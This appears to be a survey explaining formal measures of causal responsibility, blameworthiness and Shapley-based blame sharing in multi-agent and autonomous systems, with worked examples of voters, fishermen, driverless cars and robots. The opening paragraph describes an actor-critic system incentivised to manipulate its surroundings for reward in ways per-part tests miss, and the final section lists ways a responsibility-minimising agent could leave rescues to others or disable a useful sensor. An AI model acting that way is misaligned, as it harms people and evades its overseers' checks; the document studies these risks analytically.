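An AI system can have a goal that none of its parts has. An *actor-critic* system has two parts that learn together: an actor, which learns to choose actions that the critic will rate highly, and a critic, which learns to predict the reward those actions will earn. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the whole system behaves as a single agent that maximises it. The system therefore has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings when that would earn more reward, although a standard test applied to each part finds no such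 incentive. The researchers are more worried that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a collective with goals that none of them has. If such a collective caused harm in pursuit of its goal, testing each member separately for intention could find that none of them intended the harm.

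## How responsibility is divided among members of a group

A yes-or-no definition of responsibility doesn't show how responsible each agent is. A court splitting damages between several companies needs to know this, and so does an engineer deciding which of several robots to retrain first. Some measures score each agent separately, while others set a total for the group and divide it among the members.

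### How close an agent was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility scores agents separately. An agent whose action did not cause the outcome scores 0. Any other agent scores

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of changes elsewhere that would make the outcome depend on the agent's action. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

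When two snipers fire simultaneously, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because each shot would decide the outcome only if the other sniper held fire. Engineers can use the same number to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has a degree of 1, its failure alone would change the result, while a degree of 1/3 means the system can survive two simultaneous failures.

The measure ignores some differences that seem to matter. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, who might reasonably point out that 99 others voted the same way. The measure also ignores how much each agent contributed. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each action a weight and dividing the agent's own weight by the sum of that weight and the weights of the changes needed to make the agent decisive. In the river example,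 two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms, and 50 is enough to kill the fish. Each company has a degree of 1/2 without weights. With weights, the degrees are 100/160 and 60/160, or about 0.63 and 0.38. If it took 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company would be decisive and both degrees would be 1, with or without weights.

Another problem arises when agents act many times. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake, and would have made another later if it had avoided the first. Counting the later mistake as an extra change can lower the agent's degree of responsibility, so a worse policy can make it count as less responsible. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) revises the measure so that mistakes an agent would have made itself no longer reduce its responsibility.

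### The fishermen

Unlike the degree of responsibility, the degree of blameworthiness depends on what the agents expected, but it gives a strange result when many agents each expect the others to misbehave. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will, so each overfishes, and the fish die out.

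A fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. If he thinks that each of the other 99 independently has a one in five chance of overfishing, the probability of exactly nine is about 0.0017. That is his degree of blameworthiness if we ignore costs. The degrees for all 100 fishermen add up to only 0.17, although together they could easily have saved the fish.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem in 2018. They observed that a group of fishermen, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, and suggested that Chockler and Halpern's measure might help to divide it. If all 100 overfish, 90 others would have to stop before any one fisherman could change the outcome, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, and the total is about 1.1. If only 10 overfish, each has a degree of 1 and the total is 10. The measure alone therefore does not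 make the members' degrees add up to the group's.

### Dividing the group's blameworthiness

Friedenberg and Halpern first define blameworthiness for a group G. Instead of comparing two actions, they compare two epistemic states. One, E, describes what to expect as things stand. The other, E′, describes what to expect after some feasible attempt by the group to coordinate. The group's degree of blameworthiness for an outcome is the highest value, over all such E′, of

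max(0, P(outcome in E) − P(outcome in E′)) × (N − max(0, c(G, E′) − c(G, E))) / N

Here c is the cost to the group, including the cost of coordinating, and N again determines how much costs count. The fishermen might install sensors, press for a law or fine each other. Suppose the fish are practically certain to die if nothing changes, fines would cut that probability to 0.05 at an extra cost of 20, and N is 100. The group's blameworthiness is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination may cost almost as much as N, which would reduce the group's blameworthiness to nearly 0.

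To divide the total, Friedenberg and Halpern set three requirements:

- *Efficiency*: the members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the agents does not change anyone's share.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation.

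H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only one rule meets all three, the *Shapley value*. Imagine the members joining a group one at a time, and record how much each adds to the group's total on joining. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. With v(J) for the total of a group J, and n members altogether, the value for member i is:

Σ |J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! × (v(J with i) − v(J))

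The sum covers every group J that does not contain i, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J come before i. If the 100 fishermen are all alike, each gets 0.76/100 = 0.0076, more than four times the degree he had when judged alone.

Friedenberg and Halpern also work through a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill everyone wants to see passed. Four votes were needed, and five members voted no for reasons of their own. The first member thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that n members together could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost her 2,000. The table gives her results and those of four colleagues whose situations differed from hers in one respect:

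| Member | Difference from the first member | Group's blameworthiness | Own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Switching her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Thought pressure would add only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fifth | Gave each colleague a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The third member thought the group had less power to change the result, so the group's blameworthiness is lower. Her own share is higher, however, because her vote mattered more when pressure was less effective. The sixth member voted the right way but still has a small share because she could have put pressure on the others.

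Each row uses the beliefs and costs of a different member, so the last column need not add up to any of the group totals. The shares add up only if everyone is judged by the same epistemic state. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's epistemic state would be and leave open whose beliefs to use. If several machines each calculate their share from their own beliefs, the shares may therefore add up to much more or much less than the group total.

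### The icy junction

Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to games with chance. They start with a yes-or-no test for what they call *backward counterfactual responsibility*. Agent i passes the test for an outcome if there is a group J, not containing i, such that:

1. the strategies of J's members do not guarantee the outcome;
2. the strategies of J's members and i together do guarantee it.

Despite its name, Mu and Najib's test is a version of the NESS test. It differs from counterfactual responsibility defined as having been able to guarantee that the outcome was prevented. When two snipers both fire, each passes Mu and Najib's test, with J as the empty group, because either shot guarantees the death, though neither sniper could have guaranteed the victim's survival. Mu and Najib explain that their test checks whether a change in the agent's strategy could have prevented the outcome, but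 the victim would still have died if only one sniper had held fire.

One method measures how responsible each agent is by calculating Shapley values from a function v. For any set of agents J, v(J) is the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside J could have achieved, given what the members of J actually did.

In their example of two driverless cars at a snowy junction, suppose that neither car brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. The four values are:

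- v(neither car) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the chance that neither car manages to stop if both brake;
- v(car 1) = 0.6, because car 1 does not brake and car 2 does its best;
- v(car 2) = 0.2, because car 2 does not brake and car 1 does its best;
- v(both) = 1, because neither brakes.

If car 1 joins first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, and car 2 then adds 0.4. If car 2 joins first, it adds 0.08, and car 1 then adds 0.8. Car 1's share is the average of 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.4 and 0.08, which is 0.24.

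The shares add up to 0.88 because the cars had a 0.12 chance of crashing even if both did their best. Mu and Najib call this 0.88 the *attributable value*. Dividing the shares by 0.88 would make them add up to 1, but it would hide how much of the risk was due to the ice.

The same calculation works for the other combinations of actions:

| Who brakes | Probability of a crash | Attributable value | Car 1's share | Car 2's share |
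|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only car 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Only car 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that brakes has no share in any row. In the middle rows, the yes-or-no test and the shares give different results. If only car 2 brakes, a crash is not guaranteed, so neither car passes the test, yet car 1 has a share of 0.48. The shares are more useful here, since a car that drives through an icy junction without braking should still bear some responsibility even if the other car might have managed to stop.

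If chance plays no part in the outcome, the yes-or-no test leaves no responsibility gap. When an avoidable outcome happens, everyone's strategies together guarantee it, so there is some smallest group whose strategies guarantee it, and every member of that group passes the test. The contributive responsibility defined in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* also leaves no gap.

### Is responsibility like a bill?

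The Shapley value is also a common way to divide a shared cost, such as the cost of a runway. Mu and Najib prove that their shares of responsibility have three properties that make the Shapley value attractive for dividing costs: efficiency, symmetry, and the *null player* property, which gives a share of 0 to an agent that makes no difference to any group. Each property is less obviously right for responsibility than for costs.

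Efficiency is essential for a bill, which should be paid exactly once. It is less clear that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to go round. The table compares Shapley shares, calculated with Mu and Najib's v, with Chockler and Halpern's degrees:

| Case | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 vote: the winning voter | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 vote: each winning voter | 1 | 1/6 |
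| 11–0 vote: each voter | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 100–99 vote: each winning voter | 1 | 1/100 |
| Two factories dump, and both were needed to kill the fish | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two factories dump, and either was enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value distinguishes the 1–0 vote from the 100–99 vote, as Chockler and Halpern hoped it would. But it gives each factory a share of one half whether or not that factory could have saved the fish by itself. It also gives each member less responsibility in larger groups. In a firing squad of ten where every bullet is fatal, each member has a share of 1/10, and could reduce it to 1/100 by recruiting 90 more marksmen.

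Some philosophers and lawyers would reject efficiency for reasons like these. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of its ingredients, not from a fixed amount in each. Under *joint and several liability* in American law, if two people throw rocks that shatter a $100 bottle at the same moment, its owner can recover the full $100 from either. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that the law has other aims, such as compensating a victim when one wrongdoer cannot pay, and that shares matter again when the one who paid tries to recover money from the other. Efficiency therefore makes sense for dividing a payment between wrongdoers, but it is a poor guide to how serious each one's conduct was.

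Whether symmetry gives plausible results depends on what counts as the same contribution. Suppose a man kills someone while nine guards look on, any of whom could have stopped him. In Mu and Najib's model, the killing required all ten to act as they did, so the killer and each guard get 0.1. Friedenberg and Halpern's model can give a better answer because it includes the cost of acting differently. If holding back would have cost the killer nothing and intervening would have cost a guard 80, with N set to 100, the killer alone has a blameworthiness of 1 and any group made up only of guards has 0.2. The killer's Shapley value is then 0.82 and each guard's is 0.02. If intervening would also have cost nothing, all ten again get 0.1.

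Beliefs raise the same problem. If two killers poison a drink, an unsuspecting waiter serves it, and all three were necessary, Mu and Najib's model assigns each a third of the responsibility. They say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, so one can check the epistemic condition separately and excuse the waiter. His third is then assigned to nobody unless someone recalculates the shares without him.

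The null player property is the easiest to accept, but an agent who caused nothing can still be assigned responsibility under it. In late preemption, two snipers fire and the first one's bullet kills the victim before the second one's arrives. A game that records only who fired and whether the victim died assigns each sniper half the responsibility, because the second sniper's shot would have killed the victim without the first.

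Mu and Najib also state a *monotonicity* property that does not hold: if one outcome implies another, avoidable outcome, an agent's share for the second is at least as large as for the first. Suppose factories A and B both dump waste. "Both factories dump" implies "B dumps", but A's share is 1/2 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, because A has no influence over B. The proof fails because a member's Shapley value depends on the *differences* between the groups' totals, so it can fall even when all the totals rise. Friedenberg and Halpern's strong monotonicity is about these differences and does hold. Mu and Najib's version would be undesirable even if it held, since A should not become responsible for B's choice just because A made a similar one.

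Their claim that an agent's share for "one outcome or the other" never exceeds the sum of its shares for each is also false. Suppose a medical system must treat two patients from two batches of a drug, one of which is lethal, and cannot tell which. If it uses the same batch for both, they are equally likely to both die or both live. If it uses one batch for each, exactly one patient dies. Each patient's risk is 1/2 either way, so a system that uses both batches has a share of 0 for each patient's death. But it raised the probability that *somebody* dies from 1/2 to 1, so its share for that outcome is 1/2. This seems right, but a designer who added up the system's shares for each patient's death would get 0.

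### When doing better brings more blame

A machine should not be able to lower its share of blame by performing worse. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) call this requirement *performance monotonicity*. If the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent that switches to a policy with a better overall result should not get more blame. The blame they divide is for the team's *inefficiency*, the gap between what it achieved and the best it could have achieved. They prove that no rule for dividing it can satisfy performance monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property.

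The Shapley value fails in a simple example with two robots. They can earn 10 by lifting a crate together, but the second robot stands idle. The first can lift its end, which achieves nothing, or sweep the floor, which earns 1.

- If the first robot lifts, the team loses 10. The first could recover 1 by switching to sweeping, and the second could recover all 10 by helping. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 of the loss to the first robot and 9.5 to the second.
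- If the first robot sweeps, the team loses only 9. Neither robot could improve the result alone, so each is assigned 4.5.

The first robot raises its blame from 0.5 to 4.5 by doing something useful. One can defend this because a robot that holds up its end of the crate at least gives the other a chance to help. But a robot trained to avoid blame would learn to hold up a crate that nobody else will ever lift.

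Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where two agents steer one vehicle across a grid, and the second can override the first. Under the Shapley value, the second agent's blame was not lowest when it had an accurate model of the first and responded optimally to it. They propose a different rule, *average participation*. It takes the loss that each group could have recovered, divides it equally among the members who make a difference to any group, and averages over all the groups. In the crate example, it gives the first robot 2 units of blame if it lifts and 1.5 if it sweeps, so sweeping no longer brings more blame. However, if the first robot sweeps, the rule assigns blame for only 3 of the 9 units lost.

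A rule can also assign more responsibility in total than the loss. The *Banzhaf index* resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight. If any two of four agents could have fixed a problem but none of them acted, their Banzhaf indices add up to one and a half times the loss.

In practice, investigators often have to estimate each agent's policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a single best estimate typically led to too much blame for agents, and that the excess grew with uncertainty. They suggest calculating an agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest figure. This protects agents from blame due only to poor information, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned.

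### Ability and workload

At the icy junction, car 1 is more responsible because it has better brakes. Mu and Najib think this is reasonable, since an agent that can prevent a crash has more reason to try. If car 2's brakes never failed, its share for not braking would rise from 0.24 to 0.6, while car 1's would fall from 0.64 to 0.4. But if car 2's brakes never worked, its share would be 0, so an owner could escape responsibility by neglecting the brakes.

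The reply is to start the game early enough to include the owner's decision not to repair the brakes. That decision raises the probability of a crash, so it receives a share of the responsibility. If the designer starts the game at the junction, however, bad maintenance becomes an excuse for any machine. The measure does not penalize ability itself, because a car with excellent brakes has no share if it uses them.

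A related objection is that agents who do most of a shared task get most of the blame. Suppose one agent processes 90 insurance claims and another processes 10, and each gets a tenth of them wrong. If both could have avoided every error, the Shapley value assigns nine errors to the first agent and one to the second, though they were equally careful. This correctly describes where the errors came from, but it is misleading as a judgement of the agents. Dividing each agent's share by the number of claims it handled would correct this. Accounting for effort would also help, because checking 90 claims perfectly takes more effort than checking 10.

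### Scores for what happens over time

Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, do not divide a total at all. They measure separately how far each agent bears active, passive and contributive responsibility in a plan that unfolds over many steps, and give three ways to do so:

- The *proportional* measure counts the possible histories in which the relevant condition is met, as a fraction of all the histories considered.
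- The *probabilistic* measure weights each history by its probability.
- The *entropy* measure looks at how fast the number of suitable histories grows as they get longer.

In the test case, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each cooperates with probability 0.75. In one round, mutual cooperation is one of four possible histories, but its probability is 0.5625, so the first two measures already give different results.

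The entropy measure is for long-running systems. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success at every step. One task requires success at every step, and another requires it only once in every hundred steps. As the number of steps grows, the probability of completing either task without a failure tends to 0, although the second is far easier. The measure gives 0.5 for the first task and about 0.995 for the second. Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe it as reflecting how difficult an outcome is to achieve, which matters when deciding what one could have expected of an agent. It does not determine how a court should split damages, and Mu and Oren leave its connection with the Shapley value to future work.

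### The number of groups

Every extra agent doubles the number of groups that an exact Shapley calculation has to consider, and the 100 fishermen form about 10³⁰ groups. Mu and Najib's algorithm can find v for any one group in polynomial time, and it needs little memory because it handles the groups one by one, but it still has to go through all of them. Chockler and Halpern's degree does not require listing all the groups, but finding the smallest number of changes is also a hard search problem in general.

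The calculation is much shorter if many agents are interchangeable. If only the number of fishermen in a group matters, there are just 101 values to work out. When agents differ, a program can estimate each agent's share by averaging what that agent adds across a few thousand random orders. Sampling works best when contributions are fairly even. If an agent matters only in one rare combination of circumstances, the sample may miss that combination, and the agent will appear to have contributed nothing.

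## How an agent can work out and limit its own responsibility

Calculating Mu and Najib's shares of responsibility at the icy junction requires knowing what both cars did. A car that is still deciding whether to brake doesn't know what the other car will do, so it can't work out how responsible it will be. But it can consider everything the other car might do and work out how responsible each of its own options could make it. Under the definition in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, an agent *anticipates* responsibility for an outcome if, given its plan, it would be responsible in at least one possible course of events.

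An agent can anticipate responsibility that nobody would attribute to it afterwards. If two snipers both fire, neither is passively responsible for the death. But before firing, each has to allow that the other might not fire, in which case his own shot would make the difference. Both therefore anticipate passive responsibility. More generally, an agent anticipates passive responsibility exactly when it anticipates contributive responsibility, the kind based on Braham and van Hees's account, which leaves no responsibility gaps. So an agent that is still deciding can't excuse itself by pointing out that perhaps nobody will be passively responsible afterwards.

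### Comparing plans at a junction

The main example in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* is a driverless vehicle approaching a junction. It doesn't know whether a second vehicle nearby has already crossed. At each step a vehicle can move or wait. If both move at the same step before either has crossed, they collide and neither can go any further.

Suppose there are two steps. If the first vehicle's only goal is to avoid a collision, its only plan with no anticipated passive responsibility is to wait at both steps. If both vehicles do this, they don't collide, but neither crosses, and each is actively responsible for its own failure to cross. Vehicles designed only to avoid responsibility for collisions will therefore never cross.

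If an agent can guarantee a goal by itself, the plans that guarantee it are exactly the plans with no anticipated passive responsibility for missing it. Even when no agent can guarantee a shared goal alone, the group achieves it if every agent follows a plan with no anticipated passive responsibility for missing it, unless the goal was impossible from the start. Suppose two robots have to lift a table together and can't communicate. A robot that stands idle risks passive responsibility, because the other might lift, and then lifting would have been enough. If it lifts and the table stays on the floor, it isn't passively responsible, because nothing else it could have done would have helped. Robots that avoid passive responsibility therefore both lift.

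This works only if each agent has a plan of that kind, and often it does not. Suppose that neither vehicle has crossed yet, and the goal is for both to get across within the two steps:

| | Second vehicle moves at step 1 | Second vehicle moves at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle moves at step 1 | Collision | Both cross |
| First vehicle moves at step 2 | Both cross | Collision |

Each of the first vehicle's two plans might fail where the other would have succeeded, so the vehicle anticipates passive responsibility whichever it chooses. Comparing the plans by this measure therefore doesn't help it choose. The vehicles need a convention, such as priority to the right.

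### Responsibility without an excuse

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) adds a stricter kind of responsibility that an agent can always avoid. (LTLf is a logic for describing what happens over a finite stretch of time.) Its example is a robot that looks after a plant for a day. The robot decides in the morning and in the evening whether to water the plant, and it may rain at either time. In the evening the robot knows whether it rained in the morning, but not whether it will rain that evening.

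In one version, the plant should get water exactly once, and rain counts as watering. The table shows how many times the plant gets water under each of five strategies. The robot succeeds where the number is 1.

| Robot's strategy | No rain | Rain in the morning only | Rain in the evening only | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Water in the morning only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
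| Water in the evening only, whatever the weather | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Water in the evening unless it rained in the morning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Water both times | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Let E be the set of all the ways the robot thinks its environment might behave. A strategy brings:

- *passive responsibility* for failure if, for some behaviour in E, the strategy fails and another strategy would have succeeded;
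- *inexcusable passive responsibility* if, in addition, that other strategy succeeds against every behaviour in E against which the chosen one succeeds.

The robot is passively responsible under all five strategies. For example, a robot that never waters fails on a dry day, when watering in the morning would have worked. But it has an excuse, because watering in the morning would have failed if it had rained once, and the robot could not have known which would happen. A robot that waters both times has no excuse, because its strategy always fails. A robot that waters in the evening whatever the weather has no excuse either, because if it had checked for morning rain first, it would have succeeded in all the same cases and in one more.

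Going by the table, watering in the morning is inexcusable for the same reason, but De Giacomo and colleagues classify it as excusable because their model lets the environment react to the agent. The weather might stay dry if the robot waters in the morning and rain twice if it doesn't, in which case only watering in the morning succeeds. Allowing for such reactions is sensible when the environment includes people, who may respond to what a robot does, but not when it is only weather. Their descriptions of the environment list which sequences of events are possible, so a designer can't specify that the weather doesn't depend on the robot's actions. Some strategies therefore count as excusable only because the model includes weather that reacts to the robot, which could never occur.

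*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, a 2025 version of the work by De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, calls the inexcusable kind of passive responsibility *strong* and the ordinary kind *weak*, but keeps the definitions the same.

### Best-effort strategies

Both kinds of responsibility correspond to ideas from *strategy synthesis*, the automatic generation of strategies in computer science. A strategy is *dominant* if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that at least one strategy can succeed against. It is *best-effort* if no other strategy succeeds against all the same behaviours and at least one more. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a strategy avoids anticipated passive responsibility exactly when it is dominant, and avoids the inexcusable kind exactly when it is best-effort.

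Dominant strategies are rare, but a best-effort strategy always exists. If there is a dominant strategy, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones. If some strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent always choose a best-effort strategy. Suppose the plant only needs water at least once. Watering in the morning guarantees this, so every best-effort strategy guarantees it too, and a robot that never waters has no excuse if the plant stays dry.

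However, best-effort agents may fail to coordinate. At the junction, moving at step 1 and moving at step 2 are both best-effort plans for getting both vehicles across. If both vehicles move at step 1, they collide, and each has the excuse that the other might have waited.

To check whether a strategy is best-effort, a program goes through four steps:

1. It turns the goal and the description of the environment into automata, simple machines that read events one at a time and keep track of whether the goal has been met.
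2. It combines these into a game between the agent and its environment.
3. It labels each position in the game as winning (the agent can still guarantee success), pending (success is possible but the agent can't guarantee it) or losing.
4. It follows the strategy to every position it can reach. It rejects the strategy if it fails to guarantee success from a winning position, or makes failure certain from a pending one.

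One strategy for the robot is to water in the evening whatever the weather. If it has rained in the morning, the position is pending, because the plant will have had water exactly once if the robot does nothing and the evening stays dry. Watering makes failure certain, so the program rejects the strategy.

Checking for ordinary passive responsibility is simpler. The program looks for two possible histories, one in which the agent's strategy fails and one in which a different strategy succeeds. The environment must behave the same way in both histories as long as the agent acts the same way in both.

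De Giacomo and colleagues also propose running these checks after the event, considering only behaviours of the environment that fit what happened. This can give the wrong result for inexcusable responsibility. Suppose the robot waters in the morning and it rains in the evening. The robot's strategy fails against every behaviour that fits these events, so any strategy that might have worked looks better, and the check classes the robot as inexcusable. Under their own definition the robot has an excuse, because in the morning it could not rule out a dry day. To correct the check, one would look for failures only among behaviours that fit the events, but compare strategies over all the behaviours the robot had thought possible.

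### Several values at once

An agent usually has more than one thing to be responsible for. A bystander at a trolley lever will be responsible for one death if he pulls it and for five if he doesn't, so he can't avoid responsibility. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) discusses a robot called Anna who cleans a shopping centre. She has five jobs, including watering the plants and emptying the bins, and a customer called Ben may help or hinder her.

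Suppose Anna does nothing. If watering the plants was the only job she could have done, she is responsible for the dry plants. If she could have watered the plants and emptied the bins, she is responsible for both failures. The case is harder if she had time for either job but not both. She could have prevented each failure, so adding up her responsibilities makes her responsible for both failures together, as if she had had time for both jobs. Parker and colleagues rule this out by requiring that an agent responsible for a set of failures could have avoided *all of them together*. Anna is then responsible for each failure individually, but not for both together.

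Their agents rank values by priority. They compare results by how many of the most important values each satisfies, and consider less important values only to break ties. Suppose watering the plants matters more than sweeping the floor, and Anna has time for only one of them. If she waters the plants, the floor stays dirty. She could have prevented that by sweeping, but she has an excuse, because sweeping instead of watering would have been worse overall.

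Parker and colleagues also connect responsibility with *regret*, which is how far a result falls short of the best the agent could have achieved given what the others did. They prove that the strategies that minimise both ordinary and inexcusable responsibility are exactly those that minimise regret and that no other strategy dominates. This can settle a choice that the best-effort rule leaves open. In one of their tables, Anna has two strategies and Ben has two ways of behaving:

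| | Ben's first behaviour | Ben's second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's first strategy | Two jobs done | One job done |
| Anna's second strategy | No jobs done | Two jobs done |

Neither strategy dominates the other, so Anna has an excuse for either. But the first can fall short by at most one job and the second by up to two, so Anna should choose the first.

### Trading responsibility against reward

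All these methods treat remote and likely possibilities the same, and none of them lets an agent accept a little responsibility for a large benefit. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) uses probabilities and gives each agent a degree of active or passive responsibility, which the agent weighs against its reward.

In one example, two players can each go for a ball or leave it, and they collide if both go for it. A player's degree of passive responsibility for a collision is the probability that the player leaves the ball while the other goes for it, divided by the total probability of avoiding a collision. If each player leaves the ball half the time, the three ways to avoid a collision are equally likely, so each player's degree is 1/3.

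This measure gives players an incentive to be reckless, because a player's degree of responsibility falls as it becomes less likely to leave the ball. Suppose the second player still leaves the ball half the time, but the first now leaves it only one time in ten. The first player's degree falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, while the chance of a collision rises from 0.25 to 0.45. If the first player always goes for the ball, its degree is 0.

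Mu and Najib avoid this problem in their 2026 paper by using Shapley shares, which compare what agents did with the best they could have done. Agent i's utility under a strategy profile σ is:

uᵢ(σ) = (i's expected payoff) − λ × (i's share of responsibility for the bad outcome)

λ is the weight the agent gives to responsibility. Mu and Najib then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its utility by changing only its own strategy.

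They apply this to the icy junction. Braking is worth 3 to car 1 and 1 to car 2, and not braking is worth 2 and 3. A crash costs car 1 a further 3 and car 2 a further 1. With λ = 10 and the shares from the previous section, the expected payoffs and utilities are:

| Who brakes | Car 1's payoff | Car 1's utility | Car 2's payoff | Car 2's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −7.4 | 2 | −0.4 |
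| Only car 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Only car 2 | 0.2 | −4.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Whatever car 2 does, car 1 does better by braking. If car 1 brakes, car 2 does better by not braking, since its payoff is then 2 instead of 0.88. The only equilibrium is therefore for car 1 to brake and car 2 not to, which leaves a 0.2 chance of a crash.

Mu and Najib print a different answer, in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625. Their calculation gives car 1 a share of 0 whatever it does, but their definition gives it 0.64 when neither car brakes. With the printed probabilities, the cars would crash about half the time.

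In the corrected example, concern for responsibility doesn't change what the cars do. The equilibrium is the same as when λ is 0, and car 2 starts to brake only when λ is above 24. Because its brakes are poor, braking lowers the chance of a crash by only 0.08, so a small penalty doesn't outweigh the 2 units it gains by driving on. The cars' behaviour therefore depends on who sets λ and how high, and Mu and Najib give no rule for choosing it.

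### What the computations cost

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it can grow with the size of the input. The figures below are for the worst case, and many actual problems are easier.

| Task | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Compare actions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness | Polynomial time |
| Check whether a fixed plan brings passive responsibility | NP-complete |
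| Find a share of responsibility, or an equilibrium, in Mu and Najib's games | PSPACE |
| Check whether a strategy brings passive responsibility | PSPACE-complete in the length of the goal, 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the environment's description |
| Check whether a strategy brings inexcusable responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete in both lengths |
| Find a strategy that avoids either kind | 2EXPTIME-complete |

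A problem that can be solved in polynomial time is usually manageable, while an NP-complete problem, like identifying HP causes, may require a very long search. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory but may take exponentially long. The time needed for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the input. That is about four billion steps if n is 5, and about eighteen billion billion if n is 6.

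Checking for ordinary passive responsibility is easier than checking for the inexcusable kind. A program can show that a strategy is not dominant by finding a single pair of histories, but to show that it is not best-effort, the program must work out what the agent could still have achieved from each position, which means solving the whole game. The computation needed for either check grows only polynomially with the size of the strategy, so a detailed strategy is not the main obstacle, though a long list of rules about how the world works can be.

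Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can also take more computation than it seems to, because the amount depends on the number of *situations* the agent considers possible. An agent that is unsure about 30 independent yes-or-no facts has over a billion situations to consider. Mu and Najib's result is limited to outcomes that amount to reaching or avoiding some state within a fixed number of steps, and to strategies that depend only on the current state.

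De Giacomo and colleagues present their work as theory but say that existing game-solving techniques could implement the checks. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* outlines a way to check plans with standard planning software. The programmer gives the planner two copies of the world. The other agents do the same things in both, but the agent being checked may act differently. If the planner can find a case where the agent's plan fails in one copy while another plan succeeds in the other, the agent anticipates passive responsibility.

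### Whether an agent should minimise its responsibility

An agent that can anticipate its responsibility could try to minimise it. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on the definition of responsibility it uses. The table lists four kinds of bad behaviour. "Allowed" means that an agent could behave this way and still minimise its responsibility under the definition. As before, Q is the probability that the agent causes the outcome, and P is the probability that the outcome occurs.

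| Behaviour | Active responsibility | Inexcusable responsibility | Minimising Q | Minimising P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a rescue to others who may not act | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Turning off a useful sensor, if the model includes this choice | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Making an explosion certain in order to be less likely to cause it | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |
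| Relying on a very unlikely stroke of luck | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out |

**Leaving harm to others.** Suppose two lifeguard robots see a swimmer in trouble, and either could save him. A robot that stays put doesn't guarantee that he drowns, because the other may go, so it has no active responsibility. If he drowns, it has inexcusable passive responsibility, because going would have saved him whatever the other robot did. Staying also raises both P and Q, unless it is certain that the other will go.

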